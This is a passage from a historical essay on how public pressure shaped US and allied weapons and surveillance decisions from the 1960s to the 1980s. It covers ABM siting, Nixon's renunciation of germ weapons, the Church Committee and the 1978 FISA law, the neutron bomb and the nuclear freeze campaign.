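This time FOA wound down the work instead of continuing it under another name. It moved staff and equipment into materials research and ended its plutonium experiments by 1972, though it kept about two grams of plutonium and some 130 kilograms of natural and depleted uranium until the mid-1980s. Many of its weapons researchers went to work on disarmament. Alva Myrdal, whom Undén had chosen to develop a disarmament policy, had by then made Sweden a leading voice in the Geneva talks. *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) describes this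 diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans. The diplomacy gave politicians who had wanted a bomb another security policy to support.

Swedish opposition to a national bomb has continued for more than half a century since the programme ended, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Cassel and colleagues found that fear of war was only weakly and unstably linked to support for a national bomb in 2025, and that party, ideology and trust in other people explained more. Sweden has nonetheless accepted nuclear protection from its allies. It joined NATO in 2024 and now relies on American nuclear weapons. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) found no political or public support for a national weapon in March 2026, but reported that Swedish politicians had begun to speak of accepting allied nuclear weapons on their territory in wartime.

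## Missile defences near cities and germ weapons, 1967 to 1975

In 1969, Richard Nixon changed course on two American weapons programmes that had met public opposition. In March he moved a planned missile defence away from suburbs where residents were fighting it, and in November he gave up germ weapons. The missile defence survived for nearly seven years despite street protests, while Nixon ended the germ weapons programme outright even though it had attracted less attention. Declassified papers on both decisions help to explain the difference.

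### Warheads in the suburbs

For most of the 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara refused the Army's requests to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) gives his reasons: the technology was immature, the money would save more American lives if spent on other measures, and the Soviet Union might respond by building more missiles.

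In 1967 Lyndon Johnson overruled his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and decided to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. China had just tested its first hydrogen bomb, and Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, also reports pressure from hawks in Congress and from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. At this stage the political risk lay in not building the system. That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" system meant to stop a few simple Chinese missiles but not a Soviet attack.

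Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor. Spartan missiles would intercept incoming warheads up to 100 miles above the ground. Faster Sprint missiles would destroy any that got through, once air resistance had stripped away the decoys. Both carried nuclear warheads, so they only had to explode near their targets. Minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1969 give the Spartan's warhead as four megatons, roughly 250 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Sprint's as two kilotons. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* puts the planned force at 480 Spartans and 192 Sprints.

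Ten of the fifteen areas the government chose for Sentinel were major urban centres. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained in a secret memo, *Modified Sentinel System* (1969), that a radar more than about 50 miles from a city could not control the Sprint missiles that would defend the city against a heavier attack. Sites close to cities therefore kept open the option of a "thick" defence against the Soviet Union, which some of the Joint Chiefs wanted. People living near the sites would bear the risk of that option even if the thick defence was never built.

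In late 1968 Army engineers drilled test holes at five possible sites around Chicago, one of them inside the village of Westchester. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) reports that a physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed the drilling and tipped off the Chicago press. Time reported that residents of the Boston suburb of Lynnfield first became suspicious when they heard a pile driver at night. By December the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had chapters working on the issue in Cambridge, Chicago, Detroit, Los Angeles and Seattle.

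Physicists had argued that the system would not work or would speed up the arms race, but most voters found those objections abstract. The FAS now warned that a Sentinel base would be a target in a war, a "megaton magnet" for the city beside it, and critics feared that an interceptor might explode by accident. Residents could take those warnings to their representatives. The leading critics included all the former presidential science advisers, and many had worked on missile defence inside government. This fits Meyer's account of experts who take a dispute to the public, except that these experts had been winning the argument until Johnson overruled McNamara.

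### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Nixon took office in January 1969, and on 6 February his secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, halted Johnson's Sentinel system pending a review. Kissinger later said the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism". On 10 March Bryce Harlow, who advised Nixon on Congress, reported that Sentinel had "no chance whatsoever" in the Senate. He estimated that even a modified version would lose by 58 votes to 42 unless the president campaigned hard for it.

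Four days later Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of up to twelve sites that would begin at two fields of Minuteman long-range missiles, in Montana and North Dakota. At a White House press conference on 14 March 1969 he said that he had moved the sites because nothing could adequately protect the cities. Even a thick defence, he said, would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead. He argued that a defence of the missiles could be much less perfect, because it only had to save enough of them to deter an attack.

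McNamara had made much the same case against city defence in 1967, so that argument, though reasonable, does not explain why the sites moved in 1969. The secret advice to Nixon does not suggest that a new strategy required the change either. Kissinger told him that the physical differences from Sentinel were small and that none of the Joint Chiefs yet wanted to install a significant defence of Minuteman. He wrote that the government could present the system mainly as protection against China or mainly as protection for its own missiles, and he predicted that critics would see the relocation "simply as an attempt to reduce public criticism".

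The critics would have been mostly right. Harlow's count, from four days before the announcement, gives the clearest reason why Nixon could not simply keep Johnson's plan. But the minutes of the council's meeting on 5 March record a long discussion of Soviet submarines, bombers and costs and no mention of the protests. Laird's department also had its own reasons to prefer defending missiles.

The Senate fight was partly about who counted as an expert. Congressional committees had usually relied on the Defense Department and other government specialists, but from 6 March they also heard outside scientists, many of whom opposed Safeguard. Kissinger sent Harlow a list of scientists "who probably favor the ABM" under a title that described their views as unbiased. Another adviser, Patrick Buchanan, wanted to release selected secrets about Soviet and Chinese forces at the crucial moment to embarrass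 Senator Edward Kennedy.

Secrecy also let officials claim support they did not have. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel describe how officials misrepresented confidential advice on both systems. The physicist Sidney Drell, who had served on a committee that reviewed Safeguard, complained that the Pentagon's research director had credited the committee with recommendations it never made. When a report was classified, outsiders could not check such a claim unless a committee member spoke up.

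On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a move to stop Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew voted for the system. Opponents never came so close again. If Harlow's March estimate was accurate, the administration had won eight senators over in the five months before the vote.

Residents of Boston's suburbs had already got what they wanted. One abandoned radar excavation, at Sharpner's Pond, filled with water and became the centre of a park. The change moved the danger away from people near the cities while the programme went on, much as underground testing had done after 1963.

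Nixon also came to value Safeguard as something to bargain with. In a later statement, printed in *Ballistic Missile Defense*, he called limits on ABM systems essential to any agreement in the strategic arms talks with Moscow. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States kept its site in North Dakota, which became fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to deactivate it, and it left service in February 1976. The programme had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

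By then the marches were long over, so public anger can hardly have been the immediate cause of the closure. Spinardi emphasises that Safeguard's supporters had never agreed about its purpose. Some wanted only to protect American missiles, while others saw it as a first step towards defending cities. One site with 100 interceptors was not much use for either purpose, because the Soviet Union had well over a thousand missiles.

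The protests may have helped bring about the treaty, though, by pushing the sites away from cities. Kissinger expected Soviet planners to notice the change and conclude that the United States was less likely to build a city defence, the kind that most threatened their own deterrent. The closure is also evidence that a weapons system can be stopped after the government has started to build it, which opponents of such programmes often fear is impossible.

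### The sheep at Dugway

In March 1968 an aircraft testing the nerve agent VX at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, released some of it at too high an altitude. About 6,000 sheep died on ranches nearby. The public blamed the Army at once, but the report in which the Army first admitted that nerve agent had killed the sheep did not become public until 1998.

VX is a chemical weapon, and most of the anger that followed was about chemical weapons. Hearings in the spring of 1969 drew attention to the dangers of storing, moving and dumping them and of testing them in the open air. Congress then restricted these activities in a military procurement law that took effect on 19 November 1969. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists the law among the new limits on the programme. The law changed what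 an agency could do, and it did not depend on a decision by the president to give up a weapon.

The executive had begun its own review by then. On 30 April Laird wrote to Kissinger that he was worried about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes and about "our public posture", according to a note to *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), the order that started the review. Thousands of scientists had petitioned Johnson on the subject two years earlier.

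In October the National Security Council's staff summarised the findings for senior officials. They wrote that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could reliably predict the effects of an attack or confine them to the target area. Retaliation would be slow, because the victim would have to detect the attack and then wait for its own germs to infect the enemy. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make germ weapons redundant. The staff then set out four choices for the biological programme.

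| Choice | Political cost | Military value | Support among agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all germ weapons | Unacceptable | Highly doubtful | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only those meant to incapacitate | High | Little, except against poorly defended countries | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for attack and defence | High | Doubtful for attack | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | None listed | Enough for the threat | All except the Joint Chiefs |

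Officials were therefore considering the political damage before they decided. But the same paper listed almost no benefits to weigh against that damage, so a germ arsenal would have looked like a bad choice even if the public had been fairly indifferent.

Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison with germ weapons. They had caused the Dugway accident and most of the controversy in Congress, and the staff listed political drawbacks to them too. But officials believed that the Soviet Union had a stronger chemical force in Europe, many thought American chemical weapons would deter an attack, and Nixon kept them. If public anger had been the main influence on his choice, he would more likely have given up chemical weapons than germ weapons.

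### "The public relations aspect is very important"

Public opinion affected how the administration divided the chemical and biological programmes, and giving up germ weapons was partly a way to protect the chemical ones. Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014) reprints minutes of the National Security Council meeting that considered the review on 18 November 1969. Laird complained that "people who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare", and he wanted the government to treat the two separately. He had told Kissinger the night before that nobody could support biological warfare, whereas biological research was defensible.

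General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the germ stockpile and the ability to produce more. He said the programme cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, would take two to three years to reopen if it closed. But he did not press the point, and admitted that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme.

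Nixon told the meeting that public relations was very important and asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership". He also suggested moving some of the research to the health department because "that relaxes the scientists", and the government could still get the information it needed from there.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological warfare and said that the United States would confine its research to defence. His written order still allowed work on the offensive uses of germs where defence required it, and it renamed the remaining work the "Biological Research Program". Sweden's "protection research" had shown how much such a category could hide. But the United States also extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970 and destroyed its whole biological stockpile over the next three years.

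Not everyone accepts that the weapons were useless. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon ended it. If so, officials' low opinion of it may have been partly political, since a weapon that no president could easily use is less useful to a general. Still, the objections about delay and control would apply even to a germ weapon that worked well in tests. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal and little reason to promote a cheap weapon that, by the staff's own estimate, virtually any industrial country could make.

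Public pressure probably explains why Laird wanted a review in 1969 and why Nixon chose a clean, well-publicised renunciation over a quiet reduction. This does not show that the public could have forced the military to give up a weapon it valued. Mauroni thinks Congress later went some way towards doing so with chemical weapons. He writes that it continued to treat chemical and biological weapons together, which made it much harder to modernise the chemical arsenal.

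### The Soviet programme after 1972

Nixon's decision let the United States support a British proposal for an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but created no inspectorate to check compliance. According to Kissinger's briefing paper for the November 1969 meeting, the British draft provided for no on-site verification.

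The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Carter administration challenged Moscow over the outbreak, but Moscow did not admit to the illegal programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

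American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint, even with a treaty to reinforce it. Soviet citizens could not campaign against laboratories they knew nothing about, and the security services could silence anyone who tried. Foreign governments could not easily find the laboratories either, because equipment for making vaccines looks much like equipment for making weapons. Nixon promised in 1969 that American intelligence would monitor foreign germ programmes, although the council's staff had just described the threat as "undetectable". An ABM system, by contrast, needs enormous radars that satellites can photograph, so each side could check whether the other kept to the 1972 limits.

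The Soviet violation does not show that the United States was wrong to end its germ weapons programme. The staff judged that an American germ arsenal would have added little to deterrence, and the country kept its nuclear weapons. No one knows how large the Soviet programme would have become if the American one had continued. Soviet leaders might have been less ambitious without a treaty to exploit, or they might have responded to an open American effort with an even bigger one.

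The episode is also weak evidence about whether a democracy would give up a weapon it wanted while a rival secretly kept building one. The United States gave up germ weapons, which its own officials considered nearly worthless. It faced a harder choice over chemical weapons, where it believed the Soviet Union was ahead, and Nixon promised only not to use them first.

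## Spying on Americans and the surveillance law of 1978

In the 1960s most Americans knew little about their government's surveillance. They did hear about the National Data Center while it was still a proposal, and it never opened. Several secret programmes of the same period ran for years, some for decades, until someone exposed them or officials feared exposure.

### The databank that never opened

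In April 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended that the federal government gather its statistics in one centre, for researchers inside and outside government. Chartrand (1968), in *The Federal Data Center*, counts about 600 sets of records at 20 agencies, stored on 30,000 computer tapes and 100 million punched cards. Planners estimated that a first collection of 9,000 tapes would cost about $260,000 to assemble. Tax records filled 5,300 of those tapes, and social security records another 1,900.

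The centre's main purpose was to link different agencies' records. A researcher studying poverty could learn more by matching a family's tax return to its census form than by reading each agency's tables separately. But to match the records, the centre's staff would have to know that both belonged to the same family, and a file joining everything the government knew about a family would be a dossier, whatever its purpose.

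Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held hearings in the House in July 1966 and became the plan's chief opponent. According to Time, he saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, describes unusually broad opposition, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society. Edgar Dunn, the consultant who had designed the centre for the Bureau of the Budget, wrote privately that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had caused the row. He later called his scant treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

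The bureau retreated in stages. In February 1967 its director agreed that the centre would hold only statistical summaries and samples. His staff then drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it in Congress, and by 1970 the bureau's successor had stopped work on the plan.

This is a fairly clear case of a backlash stopping a programme. The public attack came first, the officials' own papers show them backing down, and the starting cost was too small to explain the cancellation. But the centre was also an easy target because it had no foreign rival to justify it and no staff or contractors to defend it, and the Census Bureau, its most likely home, took no part in the debate. Cancelling the centre did not remove the records. A Senate survey in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files, and a magazine writer pointed out that agencies could already match one another's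 data.

### How the secret files came out

The Army was already compiling dossiers on Americans when newspapers were warning that the government might do so one day. According to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*, the programme began in 1965 as preparation for riots and grew to cover clergymen, politicians, antiwar activists and civil rights workers.

Christopher Pyle, an Army intelligence officer, discovered the files by chance when he noticed a stack of computer punch cards about ordinary citizens on a tour of an Army building. Many of these people had done nothing more subversive than attend a college talk or a church meeting. According to Common Dreams (2020), Pyle left the Army in July 1968 and offered an article to The New York Times, which declined it. The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970, and 41 other newspapers carried it. Pyle described a network of 1,500 plainclothes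 agents in 300 offices, a figure quoted in History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past*.

Senior officers publicly denied the story, but Senator Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat whose subcommittee had also taken up the data centre, began to investigate. By February 1971 other former soldiers had given him statements that supported Pyle's account. The Army stopped keeping the files that year.

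In March 1971 burglars calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into an FBI field office and gave stolen files to the press, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*. COINTELPRO was the FBI's name for secret operations meant to "disrupt" and "neutralize" political groups. On 27 April the bureau formally ended all of them "for security reasons". The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) concluded that the bureau ended them because of the threat of public exposure. The termination order still let agents propose similar actions case by case, and the committee found three later examples.

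Seymour Hersh's reporting had the greatest effect on Congress. On 22 December 1974 he reported in The New York Times that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose charter kept it out of domestic security work, had spied on antiwar activists for years. The Senate, which had rejected a proposed committee on intelligence by 61 votes to 28 in 1966, voted 82 to 4 in January 1975 to investigate, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Watergate also contributed to this change. The Watergate inquiry of 1973 had already found that the White House had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable domestic operations, and Richard Nixon had resigned five months before the vote.

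### What the Church Committee found

Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led the investigation, with John Tower, a Texas Republican, as vice-chairman. The Senate's leaders chose six Democrats and five Republicans with a range of views for the committee. Church and Tower got President Gerald Ford to promise his cooperation, and their staff began with the agencies' internal records. The most useful was a CIA collection known as the "Family Jewels", in which the agency had listed its own misdeeds. Over 16 months the committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents.

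The committee held most of its hearings in private and televised a few to present selected cases. This made it harder for the agencies to argue that the inquiry endangered secrets, though critics still said so. Some also dismissed the inquiry as publicity for Church, who ran for president in 1976. Fellow Democrats sometimes complained that he conceded too much to the Republicans, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), but all 14 committee reports had support from both parties.

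The table gives the main figures, most of which come from the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The dates and monthly count for telegrams come from a more detailed study by the committee's staff, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications.

| Programme | Years | Scale |
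|---|---|---|
| CIA letter opening | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters, and an index of nearly 1.5 million names |
| FBI letter opening | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters |
| NSA copying of international telegrams | 1945–1975 | Millions of telegrams; in later years analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month |
| Army files on civilians | Mid-1960s–1971 | About 100,000 people |
| CIA files on dissent | 1967–1973 | About 300,000 names indexed, and separate files on some 7,200 Americans |
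| FBI operations against political groups | 1956–1971 | 2,370 approved actions |

The FBI's actions ranged from mailing magazine articles to college administrators to encouraging violence between street gangs and the Black Panthers. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers. They also sent Martin Luther King a tape recorded by microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he took as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

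### Why nobody objected sooner

The people under surveillance could not put political pressure on the government because they did not know, or could not prove, what it was doing. The Church Committee contrasted the programmes with earlier abuses such as the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, which the government carried out openly and the victims could challenge in court. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the committee, said his family had told him for years that the FBI was disrupting lawful protest, and he had assured them they were wrong.

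At least two attorneys general and two secretaries of defense were generally aware that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international messages, and none of them stopped it. The FBI had also given members of a House appropriations subcommittee at least some notice of its operations against Communists, but there is no record that any of them asked to know more. A few well-placed people could know about a programme without putting it at risk, because none of them had anything to gain by making it public.

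CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but their concern was its "flap potential", the scandal that would follow if the public found out. In terms of the earlier rule, they took the political loss, L, seriously but kept the chance of exposure, p, low enough to carry on for about 20 years. The NSA made a similar calculation in 1973, when it stopped accepting Americans' names for its "watch list" of people whose international messages it picked out. The attorney general had questioned whether the list was legal, and the agency feared that criminal trials would reveal its methods.

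Voters and legislators could react only after an insider such as Pyle had recognised what the punch cards were and editors had published his account.

### How the 1978 Act works

The Church Committee did not believe that exposure alone would prevent new abuses. Its staff noted that no statute would stop the NSA from restarting the watch list if the executive ordered it. Congress's main legislative response was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The U.S. House of Representatives' conference report, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), contains the text the two houses agreed on.

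The executive may use the Act only against a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power". These powers include foreign governments and political organisations, and international terrorist groups. A foreigner working for another government in the United States can qualify as an agent because of that job alone. Citizens and permanent residents qualify only if they knowingly take part in activities such as spying, sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power, or knowingly help someone who does.

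To apply for an order, a federal officer needs the attorney general's approval. A senior official, such as the president's national security adviser, must certify that the purpose is to obtain foreign intelligence and that normal investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it.

The judge must then find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the telephone line or place to be monitored. In an ordinary criminal case, the judge would need probable cause of a crime. Speech and protest protected by the First Amendment cannot be the only evidence against an American. The judge must also approve "minimization" rules, which limit what the agency keeps and shares about Americans. An order lasts up to 90 days, or up to a year if the target is a foreign government, and a judge can renew it.

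The Act could have made a large difference in King's case. It would have required the FBI to persuade a judge that King himself was knowingly working for a foreign power, but in 1963 the bureau's own intelligence division at first judged Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure".

The chief justice originally selected seven federal district judges for the court. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. If a judge refuses an application, the government can appeal to a separate panel of three judges. Most targets never learn of the order, although defendants must receive notice if prosecutors plan to use the evidence against them. An official who knowingly carries out unauthorised surveillance could face five years in prison.

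The 1978 law left much intelligence work unregulated. It did not cover surveillance of Americans abroad, and it let the NSA pick up international calls carried by radio or satellite without a court order, unless the agency was deliberately targeting a particular American inside the country. The committee's staff had warned that a growing share of calls and telegrams travelled through the air. The Act also left out informants, whom the FBI used far more than wiretaps. In a sample of the bureau's domestic intelligence cases, 83 per cent involved informants and 5 per cent electronic surveillance.

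### The bargain with the executive

By the mid-1970s the executive had its own reasons to want a law. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Keith* that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but did not decide whether it needed one to wiretap foreign agents. Officials who tapped suspected spies were therefore relying on a presidential power that a court might reject. Ford's administration supported an earlier bill in 1976, and Jimmy Carter's supported the one that passed. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, introduced that bill in May 1977. His nine co-sponsors included Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican, according to doc.surf's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

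The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to 1 on 20 April 1978, as Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 764* records. The House was much more divided. On 6 September it provisionally adopted an amendment by Robert McClory, an Illinois Republican, that would have allowed surveillance of foreigners without a warrant if the attorney general and another senior official signed a certificate. The House reversed this decision the next day by 200 votes to 176, according to Voteview. McClory then tried to exempt only official foreign powers and lost by 207 to 164.

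The final compromise gave the executive branch part of this exemption. The attorney general could approve surveillance for up to a year without a judge if it covered only communications between foreign governments or bodies they openly controlled, and was unlikely to pick up an American's communications. In return, the president lost a legal argument, because the Act repealed a 1968 clause stating that the wiretap laws did not limit the president's constitutional power to gather foreign intelligence. The House had wanted to call the new procedure the exclusive "statutory" means of surveillance. That word might have left room for a president to claim a power outside any statute, and the conferees dropped it.

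The House approved the compromise by 226 votes to 176 on 12 October, according to Voteview. That was 42 votes short of two-thirds of those voting, the share needed to override a veto, so the cross-party coalition probably could not have enacted the law if Carter had vetoed it.

### Lasting law or legal cover

The reforms outlasted the anger that produced them. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress has amended the 1978 Act many times, but the court it created still exists. Carter's 1978 executive order on intelligence lasted only until 1981, when Reagan revoked it. A new president could not revoke the limits on wiretapping in the same way, because they were in a statute.

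Critics can reply that the executive gained more from the Act than it gave up. When Carter signed it, he said it would remove doubt about whether surveillance of spies and terrorists was legal. The court approved nearly every application in its first two decades. The approval rate alone does not show whether the judges were too compliant or government lawyers dropped weak cases before they reached a judge.

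The evidence on capacity favours the critics, because the executive mostly gave up what it valued least, as it had with germ weapons in 1969. The Act required the government to get a judge's approval to tap Americans' telephones, but spying on domestic dissent had produced little that the government could use. Auditors estimated that of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3 per cent led to a prosecution and conviction. Officials valued the NSA's foreign interception far more, and they kept most of it.

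Even so, legal cover came with new conditions. Officials would now generally have needed a judge's order to copy telegrams in bulk at company offices or to put a protester in the United States on a watch list. An official who went ahead without one risked prison as well as a scandal.

A weakness of the permanent committees is that they receive secrets on the understanding that they will usually keep them, whereas the Church Committee existed largely to make secrets public. More legislators could now question a programme, but voters still depended on leaks to learn about it. After 2001, the public again learned from journalists that a president had ordered wiretaps without the court's approval.

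## The nuclear freeze, the Euromissiles and the closing of a Soviet test site, 1977 to 1992

### The neutron bomb

On 6 June 1977, Walter Pincus of The Washington Post reported that the United States was about to produce a warhead designed to kill people with radiation rather than destroy buildings with blast. He had found funding for it in the budget of the agency that developed American nuclear weapons.

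The neutron bomb, as it became known, was a small hydrogen warhead for short-range missiles and artillery shells. It released more of its energy as radiation than older battlefield warheads did. The radiation could kill Soviet tank crews, whose armour shielded them from blast and heat, and the weapon would do less damage to nearby West German towns. Supporters thought this made NATO's threat to use it more believable, and so an invasion less likely. Critics replied that generals would be more tempted to fire a weapon that did less damage.

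The weapon was less secret than it seemed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017) says that newspapers had described the idea in 1959, that Congress debated it openly in the early 1960s, and that witnesses testified about it in public a few months before the story broke. Yet *The Neutron Warhead* quotes a Post report that neither President Jimmy Carter nor his defence secretary, Harold Brown, had known that the budget they reviewed included money for it. Brown later said that without Pincus's articles the Army would have deployed the warheads and nobody would have noticed, which suggests that even an unclassified programme can go unnoticed.

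American opinion moved against the weapon fairly slowly. In August 1977 polls, Americans still favoured building it by 44 per cent to 37, and Congress approved the money that November. Agreement was harder to reach in Europe, where the warheads would have to be deployed. Van Dijk's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (2015) uses Dutch, German and American files to show how the allies reached a deadlock. Carter wanted them to promise to accept the weapon before he produced it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted Carter to decide first, and he insisted that at least one other country take the warheads too.

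The Netherlands was one of the few plausible candidates. Dutch communists ran a campaign called "Stop the Neutron Bomb", and the Council of Churches came out against the weapon. In early March 1978 the defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned over the issue. Parliament then passed a non-binding resolution against production. On 19 March, 50,000 people gathered in Amsterdam.

By that weekend NATO officials had worked out a compromise in which the United States would produce the warheads but not deploy them if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missile. Carter rejected the plan because he doubted that any ally would accept the weapon. On 7 April, in his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), he deferred production but told the Pentagon to modernise the existing warheads so that the neutron components could be added later.

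Van Dijk finds no evidence that Carter singled out the Dutch. He thinks Carter acted on a more general sense that political support had never appeared, and had asked for allied promises because he disliked the weapon. Van Dijk also gives Soviet propaganda much less weight than Western unease about the arms race. Robert Hunter, who worked on Carter's national security staff, recalled that the weapon "wasn't key to the strategy of the Alliance". As with germ weapons in 1969, opponents were challenging a weapon that the executive did not badly want.

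The deferral lasted three years, until Ronald Reagan ordered production in August 1981. He avoided another quarrel with the allies by storing the warheads in the United States. Diplomats' recollections collected by ADST, an American oral-history association, suggest that the failure also made Carter's officials more determined to succeed with their next project. In 1979 NATO agreed to station longer-range American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 to counter the SS-20s. It also offered to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons.

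### A proposal that Reagan voters liked

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg published a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Other groups had already suggested a freeze, and the Republican senator Mark Hatfield had offered one as an amendment in 1979. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes how the activist Randall Kehler took up Hatfield's idea in western Massachusetts. Kehler and his helpers collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a mutual freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts that November. The measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan that day.

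That result was a warning to the White House, because it came from voters Reagan could lose. Support spread quickly once he was in office. He began a large arms build-up, and in October 1981 he spoke publicly about the possibility of a nuclear war limited to Europe. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 60 per cent favoured a freeze, although 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign. Some supporters must therefore have first heard of the idea from the pollster.

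On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York for the freeze, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) reports that the freeze won that autumn in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) argues that the recession helped the freeze. Reagan was cutting 83 social programmes while increasing military spending, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. Some voters who backed the freeze may have cared more about jobs than warheads, and an economic recovery would weaken that part of the movement.

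The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9 in 1982, with seven Republicans in favour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the full House voted 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983 for a non-binding resolution saying that American negotiators should pursue "an immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze".

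Members had argued at length about whether the resolution would bind the president. The Republican leader, Robert Michel, compared it to "50 pounds of jello", according to Illinois Periodicals Online. Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a condition that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, NZPA-Reuter reported in *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. In a statement the next day, the president called the resolution "greatly improved" but said he could not support it (Reagan Library, 1983).

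Twenty days after the freeze vote, the House also backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which had endorsed the MX, the kind of new missile a freeze would have stopped. Reagan thanked members of both parties for it in another statement held by the Reagan Library. On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Edward Kennedy's freeze amendment (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). Maar thinks politicians used the campaign's popularity to win elections and then watered down its demand. A non-binding resolution made that easy, because members could please freeze supporters at home without giving up any weapons.

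### What the White House did about the freeze

Reagan's staff took the movement seriously well before the House did. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. On 16 April Red Cavaney, another aide, warned that the freeze could crowd out every public issue except jobs. He advised against mocking its supporters, because many held their view on moral grounds.

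The next day Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. The memo probably did not prompt these remarks, since he had already told reporters on 31 March that such a war would have no winners. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that Reagan's purpose was to calm the public and weaken demand for an immediate freeze.

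Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to argue the government's case. He later told Wittner that he had ordered the officials and all their deputies to make at least four public appearances within 30 days. In each city they had to visit a college, a civic group, a drive-time radio programme and another talk show. The effort lasted about a year.

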